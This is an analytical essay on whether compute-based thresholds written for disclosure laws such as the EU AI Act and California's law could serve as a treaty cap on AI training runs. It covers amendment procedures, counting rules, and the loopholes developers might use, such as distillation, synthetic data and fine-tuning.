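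In the EU, this growth makes the presumption wrong more often. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 27 models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then have used at most about a ninetieth as much compute as any of them, and could hardly match the most advanced. Its provider and many others would have a good case for rebuttal, so the Commission would face more and more of these cases unless it raised the threshold.

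A threshold tied to the largest existing model would avoid the extra work. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. But a cap defined this way would rise whenever somebody trained a bigger model.

A fixed cap, by contrast, has to be lowered as training methods improve. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years to keep the same effect. That is close to the level where MIRI's monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

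Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma for regulators. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it keeps covering equally capable models, but also a reason to raise it, so that it does not burden the growing number of small developers who can train such models. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model at the threshold but do not make that model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore find the Act's instruction to consider "increased hardware efficiency" ambiguous and possibly a misunderstanding.

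### How to correct a wrong figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. It does not appear to have done so yet. It can also correct individual mistakes through rebuttals and designations, so the threshold does not have to be exactly right.

The Commission can change its counting rule even more easily, because the rule is in its guidelines. It has already raised the guidelines' lower threshold, from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft to 10^23, after deciding that some of its smallest examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

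California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can act on the yearly review of the definitions. The law has no rebuttal or designation procedure to use in the meantime, but a wrong figure leads only to unnecessary or missing reports.

MIRI's draft allows the fastest changes, because the Director-General can change the compute thresholds at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Suppose tests in March show that models trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP are dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23. If either government objects, the cap returns to 10^24 in April. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, but it also lets one government prevent a permanent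 tightening.

The draft has no rule for runs already under way. A developer that had used 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the day of the change would be over the new limit, although it had done nothing wrong. It might have to stop the run, then resume it in April if the change lapsed.

Emergency powers cover the size of the cap but not the counting rule, so the technical body could add synthetic data to the count only through the ordinary procedure for changing definitions. The draft is unclear about that procedure. One article lets the technical body "propose" changes, and another lets it make them, subject to a veto. If the Council did not respond to a proposal, the parties could disagree about whether the old rule or the new one applied.

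Treaties are often hard to change. According to Scher and colleagues, no one has amended the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and its parties adapt it through review conferences every five years. For AI, they propose a conference every three years and suggest that even this may be too slow. Heim and Koessler would have regulators check their thresholds at least every couple of months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise, because Article XV lets the parties approve administrative or technical changes more easily than amendments. Scher and colleagues suggest that negotiators could add similar wording to their draft. The parties would then have to agree on which changes are technical. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 would legalise models that the treaty had banned, so many governments would insist on a full amendment. A new counting rule looks more technical, but counting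 private synthetic text could outlaw some of the same training runs as a lower cap.

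## Why might a definition written for disclosure fail as a ban on training?

If negotiators copied a domestic counting rule into a treaty, words written to decide who must report would decide which training runs may go ahead. The case against copying them rests on four premises:

1. A developer that would accept paperwork will contest every operation when the result is a stopped run.
2. Wording open enough to cover new methods does not tell anyone in advance what the treaty forbids.
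3. The EU's duties attach to models on the market, whereas a cap must reach models that nobody releases.
4. Exclusions that spare developers needless reporting leave out compute that makes models more capable.

The US rules for investors and exporters show that a prohibition can be based on a compute count, but neither set of rules stopped an American developer from training a model in the United States.

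### What a developer can win by arguing

In the EU, a developer whose model is far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP gains nothing by arguing about what counts as training compute. If its total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has the same duties whether or not 10^25 FLOP of synthetic data generation is counted. Only a developer close to the threshold has a reason to argue, and at most it would avoid the heavier duties.

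Under a cap, developers who want the strongest model they can legally train will plan to finish just below the limit. They all have a reason to argue that each category of compute should not count, because any exclusion leaves them more compute for training. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer needs 10^23 FLOP to score answers during reinforcement learning. If it persuades the authority that scoring does not count, it has about 11% more compute for everything else.

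Developers already had some incentive to game the count, though. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) shows how a developer could stay below the thresholds in Biden's reporting order and the EU's AI Act, neither of which stopped any training. For example, a developer with a model just under the threshold could fine-tune it heavily instead of training a larger successor. Erben and colleagues expect any definition to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. They imagine a provider that uses a private technique outside the official count and plans its release expecting to avoid the heavier duties. If regulators widened the definition during training, the provider would have to rethink the release.

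A cap strengthens this incentive and brings more developers to the point where it is strongest. A ban does differ from a disclosure rule in this respect, but the difference is one of degree.

### Wording that leaves room for judgement

The European Commission's general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This works in a disclosure law because a provider who is unsure what to count can ask the regulator. In its guidelines, the Commission invited providers who expected difficulties to contact the AI Office, and promised particular consideration for those who had never released a model with systemic risk.

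The same wording would work badly in a ban. Suppose a developer uses a model with 10 billion parameters to grade 15 trillion tokens of human-written text, so that it can train on the better ones. Grading takes only forward passes, so it uses

2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

If training then takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, counting the grading raises the total to 1.1 × 10^24. Grading improved the model, so it arguably "contributed", but the Commission's annex does not mention it. In the EU, the provider could ask the AI Office whether grading counts. Under a treaty with a cap of 10^24, the developer's own government would probably say that it does not, and a rival government could say that it does. Unless the parties give a court or council the power to decide, neither reading prevails. The developer would also have had no way to learn beforehand whether the run was legal, though most legal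 systems expect a prohibition to make at least that clear.

A closed list would give developers better notice of what is banned, but it would soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used other models to generate practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A list drafted in 2023 would probably have left this out.

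*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) accepts that grey areas are inevitable, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model. It proposes that developers file an itemised report justifying each exemption and estimate, and that regulators publish guidance on methods and margins of error. This suits a regulator that wants to be informed, but under a ban, a report filed after training would only help the authority identify which operations to dispute.

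Open-ended wording in a definition is a serious defect where an authority punishes finished runs, but a smaller one where it has to approve runs first. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer needs approval before any run above 10^22 FLOP, so it learns whether officials object before it spends money on the run. Two developers with similar plans might still get different answers.

### Models that never reach the market

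Under the EU AI Act, a developer takes on the duties for general-purpose models when it places a model on the market. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market.

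According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, the Act covers a model once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only the company's own staff use the system. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, though the analysis reads this exemption narrowly. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A model that a laboratory trains and then only studies or stores would therefore still seem to fall outside the Act.

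Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could use this gap by training an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never launching it, and distilling it into a smaller model to sell. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student, so the smaller model could stay below 10^25 FLOP. They add that this route depends on how thoroughly regulators check compute reports and look for models that developers keep in-house.

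For a cap, the main concern is an unreleased teacher model, because the danger that MIRI wants to prevent does not depend on anyone selling the model. A treaty that covered only models put on the market would let a government train a model of any size in a closed laboratory.

A definition written for disclosure can fail as a ban on training if it depends on the developer selling the model. This is mainly a problem with the EU's rules, not with disclosure laws in general. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required notice of any run above its threshold, and a developer in California or New York falls under the state's law as soon as it starts a large enough run. Even in the EU, a provider that plans to sell its model must notify the Commission before training if it expects to cross the threshold. Negotiators can solve the problem by applying the limit to the training run, as Scher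 and colleagues do.

### What the exclusions leave out

A regulator that only wants to know which models deserve attention can ignore some compute. Erben and colleagues would use the EU threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 covers too many. Leaving out an auxiliary model's compute will rarely change which models are on that list. A cap, however, has to ensure that models below the limit are weaker than those above it, so any uncounted source of capability directly weakens the cap.

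In a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that such methods were becoming more important. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute and was a reasonable proxy for capability. Epoch AI thought that by 2025 this proxy was becoming less reliable. The table compares its evidence with the EU's rule.

| Method | Epoch AI's evidence in 2025 | EU count towards 10^25 FLOP |
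|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o; the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute | Included |
| Distillation | DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute | Includes the student's training, but not the teacher's |
| Synthetic data | Generating data for the model phi-4 took compute worth about 25% of its pre-training budget | Included if the data is private |
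| Reward models | OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad; no compute figure | Excludes their training |

These figures need some caution. Epoch AI was guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting the model think longer when answering. Epoch AI also described phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a firmer example. It scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

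Some of these methods move compute out of the count, and others reduce the compute a developer needs. A better counting rule could include the compute used for a teacher or a reward model. Most rules already count reasoning training, but it weakens a cap because each operation seems to add more capability than another operation of pre-training would, and no list of included activities can correct for that. Model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training, also saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it takes 20–76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The EU counts the smaller model's training too, but the total is still lower.

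Developers can also replace training compute with compute at the time of use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute to answer a question usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Within limits, a model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26, if the user pays for the extra compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for this when calculating thresholds. It is hard to see how a treaty could add this compute to a training total, though, because a model can be run indefinitely. Limits on the chips that run models would be more practical.

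Pistillo and Villalobos's own remedy for fine-tuning shows how a sensible reporting rule can become an allowance under a cap. They wanted to count fine-tuning only when it was large enough to create new general capabilities, because regulators could not follow every small modification. One website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. From published scaling data, in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, they calculated how much extra compute lowers the loss by 2%, a change too large to be noise:

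0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute.

They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that US regulators ignore fine-tuning below that level. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP used the same rule, a developer could pre-train up to the limit and then add 1.49 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning without counting any of it.

### How much compute comes after pre-training

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a reasoning stage that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would catch up in roughly half a year. Epoch thought reasoning training could soon take most of the compute used to train frontier models.

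The public evidence from 2026 does not show this happening, but that evidence comes from outside the leading companies. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours in one measured pipeline, or 17% of total compute. That figure excludes the compute used to generate data beforehand. The paper predicts that the share will rise as models write longer chains of reasoning and use more tools.

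*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best share of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Both models are tiny. Llama 3.1 405B has almost 600 times as many parameters as the larger one. Results changed little near the best split, so a developer could choose a rather different share without losing much.

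Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned in a 2026 newsletter that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers had probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. It also said that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking time, adding compute at the time of use often seems more worthwhile than doing more reinforcement learning.

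A rising share of compute for post-training would not by itself let developers escape a rule that adds post-training to pre-training, as the EU and the American states do. But the total would be a worse guide to ability, because two models with the same total could differ greatly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a rising share could make the limits tighter. A developer that spent 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training and 2.5 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning would use two and a half times the draft's cap on post-training.

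### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues would remove most of the exclusions. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for creating and curating data, training a teacher model, and multiplications by zero that the chips perform anyway. They would also count discarded work. Developers often train several versions with different settings and keep the best, or train, test and retrain until they are satisfied. A discarded version contributes nothing directly to the final model's parameters, but Casper and colleagues regard it as integral to development.

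The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues disagree because they think this would encourage developers to move work into the exempt categories. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 had learned a great deal from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out R1's training.

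The amount of compute at stake is large. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
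| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

These figures measure money rather than FLOP. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, so the multiples would be smaller in FLOP. The estimates also cover whole companies, each with several models. But they suggest that a cap on projects would be several times stricter than a cap of the same size on final runs. If the ratios carried over to FLOP, a project cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave about 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^23 for the final run.

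Counting discarded work would spare inspectors from judging whether an experiment had failed, a judgment that can change the EU's total. They would still have to decide which project the experiment belonged to, and a company developing five models could assign a shared experiment to whichever one had room under the cap. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a company's research is never fully separate between projects, and rely on itemised reports to keep developers honest. That may be enough for a disclosure law, but under a cap the assignment could decide whether a run was legal.

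Their own exemptions would also need tightening. They would leave out open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, partly because the records are poor. To stop developers from publishing half-finished models to avoid the count, they suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Under a cap, a developer could publish a base model trained up to the limit, wait seven months, and then train it further with the count back at zero. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues oppose that exemption because safety training can add capabilities.

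Whole-project counting would capture little of the benefit a developer gets from another developer's closed model. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. Casper and colleagues would count an estimate of the compute used to answer such queries. If, for illustration, each exchange had 1,000 tokens and the model had a trillion active parameters, the answers would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 3% of a cap of 10^24. The compute used to train Claude would apparently not count, since MiniMax did not pay for it.

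As Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably convert a teacher model's contribution into a share of the teacher's training compute. This is a strong objection to treating the total as a measure of capability, but it matters less for a ban, which does not need to divide the teacher's compute fairly. The US export control on model weights, for example, added a private teacher's entire training compute once the teacher's data passed a certain share.

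An all-or-nothing rule can be harsh, however. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the EU and US duties to any model distilled from one above the threshold. Six people built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A disclosure law with this rule would require a team like that to file reports, but a cap with the same rule would ban its model because of the compute OpenAI had used.

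Pistillo and Villalobos also propose dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models. They assume a tenfold saving in compute partly because distilled models can be ten times smaller than their teachers, but a reduction in size is not quite the same as a saving in compute. In one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Negotiators who wanted a lower threshold for distilled models would have little solid evidence for how much lower to set it.

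### A low cap and limits on research

MIRI cites Casper and colleagues, as well as Pistillo and Villalobos, on the ambiguities in counting FLOP, but it relies on its low cap and research restrictions rather than on a better way of counting. It also argues that compute tracks capability more closely while research is restricted.

Banning the development of better training methods is a reasonable answer to future savings in compute, because a run of 10^24 FLOP should then produce roughly the same quality of model in five years as on the first day. It is a weaker answer to methods that already exist. MIRI says that developers could keep using algorithms from before the agreement, and those include distillation, reasoning training and synthetic data. Existing models above the cap would also remain available as teachers. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP and a tenfold saving from distillation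 would match an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

Some evidence supports MIRI's hope that small models will stay limited. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Developers had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects. On that evidence, a low cap would allow impressive narrow skills but not a strong general model. The findings are of little use for judging models trained close to 10^24 FLOP, which can be much larger.

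The premise about exclusions therefore holds up better against objections than the other three. Negotiators could count private teacher models, reward models and synthetic data if they accepted some harsh results and incomplete records. But they could not write a counting rule that corrects for better methods, so they would need to set the cap some margin below the level they fear, and nobody knows what that level is.

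### What a treaty could still use

Disclosure rules have given developers in different countries a common way to describe a run. *Thomson* (2026) gives the training compute of the Thomson 1 family of models using the EU's hardware formula, and breaks the total down by stage. During each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 additional chips ran a language model that scored the answers, and the developers counted those chips as a separate block. They also measured utilisation while training the smaller model and used the results in their estimate for the larger one. An inspector could ask for the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation behind each block without first agreeing on what counts.

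Researchers are asking for the same kind of detail. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers, and recommends that papers report each part. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends reporting costs for each stage.

Itemised records are more useful to a treaty than totals because negotiators can apply their own rule to them later. Suppose a developer in the EU used 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^23 for scoring answers and 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. It would notify the European Commission of a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If a treaty left out synthetic data, the figure would be 8.5 × 10^24, but nobody could work that out from the total alone. Epoch AI's public estimates combine pre-training and post-training compute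 but leave out synthetic data, so its figure for the same model would be lower than the one in the notification.

Records of past runs could help the parties assign compute totals to older models and see which abilities appeared at which amounts of compute. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI thinks compute has a role in policy, partly because outsiders can compare it across companies. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators three times: when they commit the compute (usually three or four weeks before training), when training ends, and when the model is final. Treaty inspectors would need notice on much the same schedule.

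Providers notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, and American thresholds are higher. Negotiators who chose a cap near 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to collect most of the records for smaller models themselves.
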